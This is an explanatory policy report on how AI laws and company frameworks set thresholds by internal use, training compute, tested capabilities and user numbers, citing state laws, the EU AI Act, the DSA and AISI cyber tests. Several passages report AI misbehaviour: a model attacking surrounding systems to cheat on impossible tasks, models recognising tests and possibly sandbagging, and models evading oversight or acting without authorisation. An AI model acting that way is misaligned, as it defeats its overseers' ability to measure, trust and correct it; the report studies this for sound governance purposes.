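Employees can fill part of this gap. California protects whistleblowers whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer in another department who notices such a risk may not be protected. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

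### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California and New York address internal use more directly than most jurisdictions do. Both states require public transparency reports only at release, but they also impose some earlier duties on large frontier developers.

| Law or bill | Begins at release | Applies to internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public transparency report | Safety framework and confidential risk summaries, for large developers |
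| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same, plus registration |
| EU AI Act | Most duties for general-purpose models | Disputed |
| FRONTIER Act, not passed | Public transparency report | Risk reports from large developers, and emergency orders against any frontier developer |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The New York State Senate's version is slightly stricter because a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Both states keep the summaries from the public, although New York can share them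 with other government bodies.

The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so one company might apply the word to a coding agent that 50 engineers use every day, and another only to an agent that works across the whole business. The ambiguity matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the duty to send summaries doesn't depend on that word.

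A more serious weakness is that the states receive summaries without the underlying test results, so they cannot independently check the summaries. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, which may help because auditors will be able to compare a company's framework with what it does in practice.

Both laws also leave out many internal incidents. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer whose model reached the internet without injuring or deceiving anyone would therefore have nothing to report. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists loss of control without mentioning injury.

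The bill's emergency orders could halt internal use as well as a release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

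These orders would apply to a model with no customers, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the 2026 incidents clearly came close to that. Officials would also have to learn of the danger in time, and only very large developers would have a licensed verifier required to report it.

### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name, but Pistillo argues that it covers much internal use, mainly because it treats models and systems differently. The Act applies to systems put into service, including for the developer's own use, so it would cover a coding agent for staff in Dublin. It covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, which seems to exclude internal ones. But Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

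Companies generally have to build a model into a system to get much work out of it. A set of weights can't edit code or run an experiment until engineers connect it to software, files and computers. On Pistillo's reading, the Act therefore covers most powerful models in internal use. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to a company's weaker internal systems but not to those built on its most capable models.

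The main counterargument is that the same recital exempts a provider's own model from the model duties when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo also concedes that "placing on the market" doesn't naturally suggest use by the company's own staff. Recitals aren't binding on their own, so neither passage settles the matter.

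The European Commission's guideline on internal use follows the recital. A model that screens applicants for jobs in Dublin would count as placed on the market because it affects people's rights. A model that keeps a public chatbot's servers running probably would too, because the service depends on it. An agent that designs experiments for next year's model is harder to classify, because the company could keep selling its current products without it.

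The test is also hard to apply in advance. An internal agent that broke into a French hospital's records would certainly affect people's rights, but the developer would have had no reason to expect this when it started using the agent. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the AI Office had promised to clarify developers' duties before market entry, but the guidelines do not significantly explain them.

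Developers might also rely on the Act's exclusion for scientific research. Pistillo interprets it by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it, but not an agent that improves the company's next commercial model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the Commission could interpret the exclusion more broadly to include research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

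Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act requires some connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the system or its output. An American developer that used the system and its output only in California would probably be outside the Act.

Regulators would also learn less about a covered internal model than about a released one. Under the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, a developer must submit a detailed report when it places a model on the market. For models that stay internal, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly see a high-level safety framework and reports of any serious incidents.

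### Do release duties encourage secrecy?

A company that uses a model only internally can benefit from it while avoiding duties that begin at release. Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable systems may therefore stay inside companies, where oversight is weakest.

There is little evidence that companies have kept AI systems internal for longer to avoid legal duties. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months when none of the laws imposing these duties existed. It said it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, and Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to prevent misuse. METR's estimate that internal systems are two months ahead of public ones comes from early 2026, just after California's law took effect, but a company could simply need two months to test a model and prepare a launch. A lead that grew after new duties took effect would be better evidence.

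OpenAI's governance framework, written partly in response to California and EU law, is weak evidence that companies fit their procedures to legal triggers. Its risk procedures apply to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The framework doesn't show that OpenAI delayed a release to avoid a legal duty. The 2025 version of the company's separate Preparedness Framework also required safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, "irrespective of deployment plans".

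Revenue gives developers a strong reason to release their models. Suppose a developer could make $300 million in profit by selling a model for three months, or gain a research lead worth $100 million by keeping it private for that time. If release triggered a duty that cost $20 million, the company would still sell. If the lead were worth $290 million, the duty would lead the company to keep the model private, because selling would bring in only $280 million after the cost of the duty. If the lead were worth $400 million, the company would keep the model private even without the duty.

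The transparency report that California requires at release costs far less than $20 million, so the requirement should affect very few decisions. Prior approval could have a larger effect, especially if it took months and competitors could use their own models internally in the meantime. Revenue may also become a weaker incentive to sell as AI gets better at research, because developers have a limited number of chips, and those serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. A laboratory that is funded by investors and doesn't plan to sell anything soon has little of this incentive to begin with.

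### The cost of regulating research

Legislators could remove any incentive for secrecy by applying the same duties as soon as a company uses a model internally. But a developer may produce hundreds of experimental versions that it never releases. Suppose it trains 200 versions a week and each review takes 40 hours of staff time. Reviewing every version would require 200 full-time staff, while reviewing only five a week would require five.

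Kwon and Casper suggest choosing which internal systems to review by what they do, whatever the company calls them. A review might be due when the company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with weaker safeguards. These criteria are close to the actual sources of danger, but a regulator would depend on the company to report which systems meet them. Their alternative is a threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model after training. That would be easier to verify, but it would include harmless systems that do a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that acts only briefly.

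A trigger based on use for important work would also have missed OpenAI's September incident, because the model was still in training. A rule about network access would have applied regardless of the model's stage or purpose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written about the August pause, acknowledges that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow".

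The risk of theft is another reason for some duties to start before a sale. An unreleased model may be worth more to a spy than anything on the market, but protecting it can mean isolating computers from the internet, restricting staff access and checking suppliers. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from accepting the expense and delay. If every frontier developer had to meet the same security standard, none would fall behind by meeting it.

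Oversight creates a security risk, because a regulator that holds detailed test results or model weights becomes a target too. It would need secure facilities and staff who could understand the material. Banking and nuclear regulators already handle confidential information of this kind, and nuclear inspectors work on site, so a company's most sensitive records need not leave the building.

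## Training compute and dangerous capabilities as thresholds

A developer can know a model's training compute and its results on tests of dangerous abilities well before first selling it, so a threshold based on either can cover a model that is never released. Legislators have mostly chosen compute, which matters to them only as a sign of what a model may be able to do, while AI companies have based their own policies on tested capabilities.

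### Estimating training compute

For each token of training text, a computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights.) Engineers therefore use a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) operations, or 1.2 × 10^26. That is just above the US threshold of 10^26 and 12 times the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says the leading models of the time were trained on around 15 trillion tokens. Training the same model on that many tokens would take 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds only the EU threshold.

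For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Entering all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 and put the model in the EU's upper tier.

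Outsiders can't say exactly how many models pass each threshold, because leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, relying partly on its own estimates, and the total has surely grown since.

### Why legislators chose compute

When governments began drafting these rules, larger training runs were producing better models fairly predictably. Caputo explains that regulators could roughly forecast a model's abilities from the computing and data used to train it. They could also see who was preparing a large run, since it takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Toner and Fist, summarizing an early series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, add that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, because the largest runs cost tens or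 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The two compute thresholds have different legal effects. In the EU, exceeding 10^25 creates a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier, and the Commission can also place a model there because of its capabilities. Caputo expected the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, since an office with limited staff needs some way to decide which models to examine. Under the US state laws, capabilities can't substitute for compute, so a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 has no duties, however dangerous the models are and however much it earns.

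### Where compute misleads

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as the one in the example would then need 4 × 10^25 operations after one year, below the American threshold, and about 4.4 × 10^24 after three years, below the European one. The law would stop covering new models of that kind while more companies became able to afford them.

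A fixed threshold also continues to cover models that are no longer remarkable. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier": the most advanced models at a given time, and all models above some level of risk. They favor the first because the aim is to learn about systems whose abilities nobody yet understands. A fixed threshold would need regular revision to keep tracking the most advanced models.

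Distillation, or training one model on another's output, lets a developer leave much of the computing out of the count. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that this figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model whose output helped train V3. New York's first bill had a clause for such cases, but the legislature later dropped that clause.

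Developers also use computing after the main training run, known as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the ones that score well. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the 500-billion-parameter model wrote and learned from 5 trillion tokens, this would add 2 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the original run. California's definition counts this later training, but a regulator who looked only at pretraining would miss it.

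The definition counts only training compute, so it excludes the computing a model does when it is used. A 500-token answer from the same model takes about 5 × 10^14 operations. If the model first generates 500,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses a thousand times as many and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed.

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining was reaching its limits. His objection to compute thresholds doesn't depend on the answer, because some important gains now come from outside pretraining either way.

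### What to count

A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which operations count. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model, each with 4 × 10^25 operations, and releases the best. If only the released version counts, the model is well below the US threshold. If all three count, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving discarded versions out. Casper and colleagues would include them, along with the compute used to prepare data or to train a "teacher" model for distillation.

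One proposed exemption would let a developer that downloads someone else's open model leave out the compute used to train it, partly because the developer often couldn't find out how much was used. To stop companies from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving out its compute, regulators could still count the compute for anything the same developer had released in roughly the previous six months.

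The other exemption is for work that only makes a model safer, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data. The FRONTIER Act's spending test has no such exemption. To limit disputes over what counts as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require an itemized report that auditors can check, with a justification for each exclusion.

They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would be enough to trigger a duty. Machine-written text is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while expert-written text is expensive but takes almost none, so a developer could stay below a single threshold by switching from one to the other. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, so a developer could still avoid it this way.

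Better accounting would close some loopholes, but compute would still be an indirect measure of danger. Stricter duties would also give developers more reason to look for new loopholes. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its capability thresholds at two levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical model.

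In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, among other areas. The company runs early-warning tests to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches one of these levels. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 policy made such responses less automatic.

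| Company and threshold | Ability | Tests | Safeguard | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Amplifying existing routes to severe harm | Automated tests and expert assessment | Enough protection to minimize the risk sufficiently | Before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Opening new routes to severe harm | The same | The same standard, for a greater danger | During development and before release |
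| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Substantial help with attacks that cause severe harm | Early-warning tests | Safety case and protection of the weights | Before external launch |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Greatly speeding up AI development | Early-warning tests | The same | Also before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic, weapons (2025 policy) | Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Automated tests and trials with experts | Filters against misuse, stronger protection of the weights | By release, for Claude Opus 4 |

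OpenAI's Astra model shows how such a threshold works in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, and it delayed parts of the model's development while it tested its protections. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 more recently discovered flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

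The rating led to work on two dangers, that criminals might use the model and that the model might take actions nobody had authorized. OpenAI notes that unauthorized actions could also happen during internal development, when there are no customers. In OpenAI's tests for criminal use, Astra refused 91.5% of the time when testers tried to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model, although OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring outside it.

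### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network that it calls Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to learn whether a model could find and exploit a way into a carefully designed network by itself. AISI had planted weak points in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

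GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical time and expense:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
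| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI tested them without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and it warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results don't reflect performance with those safeguards on. The network had automated defenses, but no security team was watching it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. They had no login details, however, and no internet connection. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in.

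Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about how GPT-6.2 Astra performs on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But repeated runs on one network don't show how the model would do on a different one, especially one with people defending it.

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results mainly address the condition about planning and carrying out a whole attack, since a test on one simulated network can't show what a model would do against "many" real systems.

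Even so, the change since the spring is striking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier, 32-step AISI simulation, which AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

No commercial trigger could have separated the model that failed on Zero Energy from the two that succeeded. All three belong to the same company, so a revenue threshold would treat them identically, and all three were for sale before AISI published its results. Token price doesn't indicate the ability either, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke in for less than half the cost of its predecessor's attacks. The 10^26 compute threshold may not have separated them either, since a leading developer's models in 2026 could easily all exceed it.

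### What a test can miss

AISI described its result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A success proves that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure may mean only that the testers didn't give it enough time or the right instructions. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better instructions.

Chance can also hide a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at some attack, a laboratory that makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success. A criminal paying $168 per attempt would need about 20 attempts on average to succeed, at a total cost of $3,360. To detect such an ability, testers have to run many attempts or give partial credit for progress, as AISI did when it counted completed steps.

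Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's success rates as 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra would therefore have fallen below a regulatory threshold set at that category, even though it had a perfect record in its completed runs against AISI's network. It also did worse on Irregular's medium challenges, at 30%, than on the hard ones, so testers' difficulty ratings don't always match how hard the challenges are for a model.

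A capable model may also realize that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. He worries that models may perform badly on purpose (sandbagging), and notes that scores on some tests of biological knowledge had fallen slightly. Such a small fall has many possible causes and is weak evidence of sandbagging, but low scores are harder to interpret when a model may have failed deliberately.

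A model's ability to recognize tests undermines positive results less than negative ones. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the skill to do so whether or not it recognized the simulation. Test recognition is a much bigger problem when testing how a model chooses to behave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models nearly impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have been more likely to recognize the opportunity as a test. A threshold that triggers heavier oversight after a success therefore has stronger evidence behind it than a rule that lifts oversight after a clean result.

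### Companies that set their own thresholds

A developer that chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguards has a conflict of interest. It also decides how sure it must be that the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean reducing the chance of disaster to one in a hundred or to one in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that a promise with no stated level of assurance isn't much of a commitment. It adds that the framework included little about the tests themselves, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model rated Critical.

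OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly answers the last point. When Astra came close to the Critical level, the company held back training runs and delayed the release, at some cost to itself. It then decided on its own that the new safeguards were good enough, and put the model on sale the same month. There is still no stated level of assurance, so outsiders have no number to check that decision against.

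Outside testing is a good way to address the conflict of interest. AISI doesn't profit from sales of the models. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, another British government body, reviewed the design. Its result also supported OpenAI's rating of the models' capabilities. A rating that a developer and an outside tester both reach using different tests deserves more confidence than one reached by either alone.

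The timing was less satisfactory. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17, and AISI published its results on December 1. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for more than two months. AISI confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already given, so this case can't show what would have happened if the two had disagreed. AISI has no power under British law to stop a release, and it depends on developers for early access to their models.

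Outside testers face the same technical problems as the companies. They can miss an ability, and a model can recognize their tests. Good tests also soon become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on the same network, so nobody can use it to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

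A legislature could use compute to decide which models must undergo outside testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards those models need. The compute threshold would have to be low enough to include efficient and distilled models, so many harmless models would also need testing. To manage this, Toner and Fist suggest that a law either start with a narrow group and add models that meet other criteria, or cover a broad group and let developers show that their models should be exempt. The broad approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best. But an exemption based on tests that found no danger should expire when the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or lets it run for longer.

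## Numbers of users as a threshold

A user count measures how many people a system reaches, whether or not they pay. It is a suitable threshold for harms that happen in a small share of ordinary conversations, such as bad medical advice, manipulation, or a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 such users a week, and one with 45 million would have 67,500. If both services mishandled one case in 100, the first would fail one or two people a week and the second would fail 675.

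A service has no users until it is released, so user numbers work better as a trigger for ongoing duties than for a review before launch.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has the best-known threshold of this kind. Its heaviest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly "active recipients" in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more.

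Under the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a person can be an active recipient without registering or buying anything. Someone who only looks at listings on an online marketplace counts. A search engine's users count only if they submit a query and see the results. Where possible, companies should count someone who uses both a phone and a laptop only once, but the guidance neither requires nor permits them to track people to find duplicates. Companies may leave out bots they can identify.

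The figure is an average over six months, so it lags behind a fast-growing service. If a service has 20 million users in the first month and gains 10 million in each of the next five, it ends with 70 million users but an average of 45 million. Companies have to publish the figure only twice a year, although regulators can ask for more frequent reports.

Once a service passes 45 million users, the Commission must formally designate it before the duties apply. They begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. A company can't avoid designation by withholding its user figures, because the Commission can rely on other information. The designation ends only after the service has stayed below the threshold for a full year.

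A designated service must assess its risks to children, mental health, elections, public security and fundamental rights, among others, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also pay for independent audits and give outside researchers access to data. It must repeat the risk assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The DSA therefore requires services that are already large to review some new features before launch, even if those features are free or labeled a "preview".

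### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI publishes a figure only for ChatGPT's search features:

| Period ending | Average monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. ChatGPT search had slightly fewer users than the threshold in one report and nearly three times the threshold in the next.

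OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly ChatGPT users on October 22, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, more than ten months later. Nobody disputed the number, but the DSA covers only certain kinds of service, and the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot was one of them. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, more than 14 months after it first reported a figure above the threshold.

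It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. A teenager who confides in the chatbot without triggering a web search isn't counted among the 185.6 million, yet many of the alleged harms occurred in such conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversations. She adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield.

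Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the required risk assessment could cover ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search, because a designated company must assess risks from its service's "related systems". The DSA's purpose supports this reading, since the duty to assess risks to mental health would achieve little if it covered only search results. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which gives OpenAI a precedent for excluding the chat function.

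A chatbot that neither searches the web nor spreads users' posts to the public would probably fall outside the DSA's special duties however many people used it. A legislator who wanted to cover chatbots because of their reach would do better to name them in the law.

### California and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, had a much lower threshold for its first two months. As Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains, it applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was open to the public in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users. These providers had to embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems made, offer users a visible label, and run a free tool for detecting the marks. On September 30, California removed the user threshold with immediate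 effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers every publicly accessible generative AI system in the state.

Removing the threshold makes sense for the duty to mark images, because if only large services do it, a forger can switch to a small one. The fixed cost of marking may also be modest, which lowers the break-even number of users. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that the amending bill, as it stood in August, would let providers rely on a third party's verification tool, so a small company wouldn't have to build its own. The old definition also didn't say where the million visitors had to live. Read literally, it covered a Japanese image generator with 1.1 million users in Japan and three users in California.

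South Korea uses a daily count for a narrower purpose. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires some foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a local representative, who deals with the authorities on their behalf. Under the Act's implementing decree, a company needs one if in the previous year it had at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in total revenue, at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least one million daily users in Korea during the last three months of the year. Using both revenue and user tests lets the rule cover popular free services as well as companies that sell to a few large businesses. The Act's safety duties for models depend on training compute instead.

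A service with one million daily users has one million monthly users if each person uses it every day, but ten million if each uses it on three days out of 30. A daily count gives more weight to habitual use, so it is a better guide to dependence or manipulation, while a monthly count is closer to the total number of people exposed.

### H.R. 8094

A bill in Congress combines a user count with other measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would cover a company that provides the use of a foundation model, or services from one, if the model meets any one of four tests:

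- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights, among other things
- it has more than 10 million monthly users in total
- it has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if users typically download it once
- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning

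The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules requiring these companies, including non-profits, to disclose information about their training data, the model's limits, and its performance on questions about medicine, weapons, elections and other sensitive subjects. Meeting any one threshold is enough, so a company whose model has enough users is covered even if it used little compute. The FTC could also raise or lower the numerical thresholds, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise them.

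The first test is very broad. A model that writes persuasively could threaten consumer protection, and the bill doesn't specify what score counts as high performance or who measures it. The numerical tests are cruder but give companies more certainty. The clause on updating thresholds also needs redrafting. It refers to a number of "monthly output instances" in the first test, but that test contains no such number, so the reference is probably left over from an earlier draft.

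A user threshold also creates a timing problem. The bill calls for transparency "before commercial deployment" and throughout a model's life, but a model that qualifies only because of its popularity would make its first required disclosures after it had gained many users. Small and new businesses would get a three-month grace period without penalties, which partly addresses the problem.

The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on March 26, 2026, and Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* lists no later action. The bill has the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

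| Law or bill | What it counts | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly recipients of one platform or search engine in the EU | 45 million | Risk assessment, mitigation, audits |
| California AI Transparency Act, until September 30, 2026 | Monthly visitors or users of a generative AI system | More than 1 million | Marks on media, detection tool |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Daily users in Korea | 1 million, or one of the revenue tests | Local representative |
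| H.R. 8094, not passed | Monthly users of a model, including through other companies | More than 10 million, or one of three other tests | Disclosure |

### Accounts, business customers and private copies

Companies often count accounts because that is what they have records of. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million active accounts in the EU, and 15% of its users have two, one for work and one for home. The number of people is about 43.5 million, which is below the DSA threshold. The company might know that many users have two accounts but not how many, and the rules on tracking limit how it can find out. When families share an account, the number of accounts understates the number of people. These errors matter only near the threshold, and ChatGPT search has four times the required number of users.

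Access through other companies causes much larger errors. Suppose a developer has no chatbot of its own and sells access to its model through a programming interface to 2,000 businesses:

| Customers | Users of each customer's product | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 small businesses | 1,000 | 1.9 million |
| 90 medium-sized businesses | 100,000 | 9 million |
| 10 large businesses | 3.91 million | 39.1 million |
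| 2,000 customers | | 50 million |

The model has 2,000 paying customers but up to 50 million users. The DSA counts each service's users separately, so none of the 2,000 products would come close to its threshold, even if all of them were search engines. H.R. 8094 handles this case better because it counts all of a model's users together, including "users of second party entities".

The developer may still not know the total. It sees only requests from its customers' servers, so it would need its customers to report their user numbers. The same person may also use several of the products. If the average person used two, the model would reach 25 million people. In the extreme case, where everyone who used a smaller product also used the largest one, it would reach only 3.91 million, which is below the bill's threshold. A legislator could avoid most of this dispute by letting the FTC add up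 the customers' figures without removing duplicates, and setting the threshold higher to compensate.

H.R. 8094 covers anyone who provides "services from" a popular model. Read literally, that wording would include even a shop with a small chatbot built on such a model. For products built on a covered model, though, the bill mostly requires a link to the original developer's disclosures and information about any significant changes. The FTC must also give a company at least 14 days' notice that it is covered before taking action against it.

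Users of private copies are even harder to count, because the developer can't see who uses a model's weights after someone downloads them. One download by a hospital group might serve 10,000 patients, while a software company's automated system might download the same file thousands of times for a single product. A monthly download count also leaves out everyone who downloaded the model last year and still uses it. H.R. 8094 exempts "fully open-source" models, a term it doesn't define, so its download test would matter mainly for downloadable models with restrictive licenses, such as Llama 3.3.

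Agents also weaken the connection between the number of users and exposure. If one marketing company sets 1,000 agents to work and each writes to 2,000 people, the developer has gained one user, but two million people have received messages from its model. For a system like this, the number of people it contacts or actions it takes would measure exposure better than the number of people who give it instructions.

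### Dangerous tools with few users

A user threshold also fails to cover a dangerous tool that few people use. Just over 50 organizations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first. Even if each had assigned 1,000 employees to the work, the model would have had about 50,000 users, a twentieth of California's old threshold. The low count did reflect some reduction in risk, because limiting access was a safeguard. But if a thief had stolen the model, the count would have risen by only one. Capability tests can identify such a model even when it has few users, so the first test in H.R. 8094 is worth keeping despite its vague wording.

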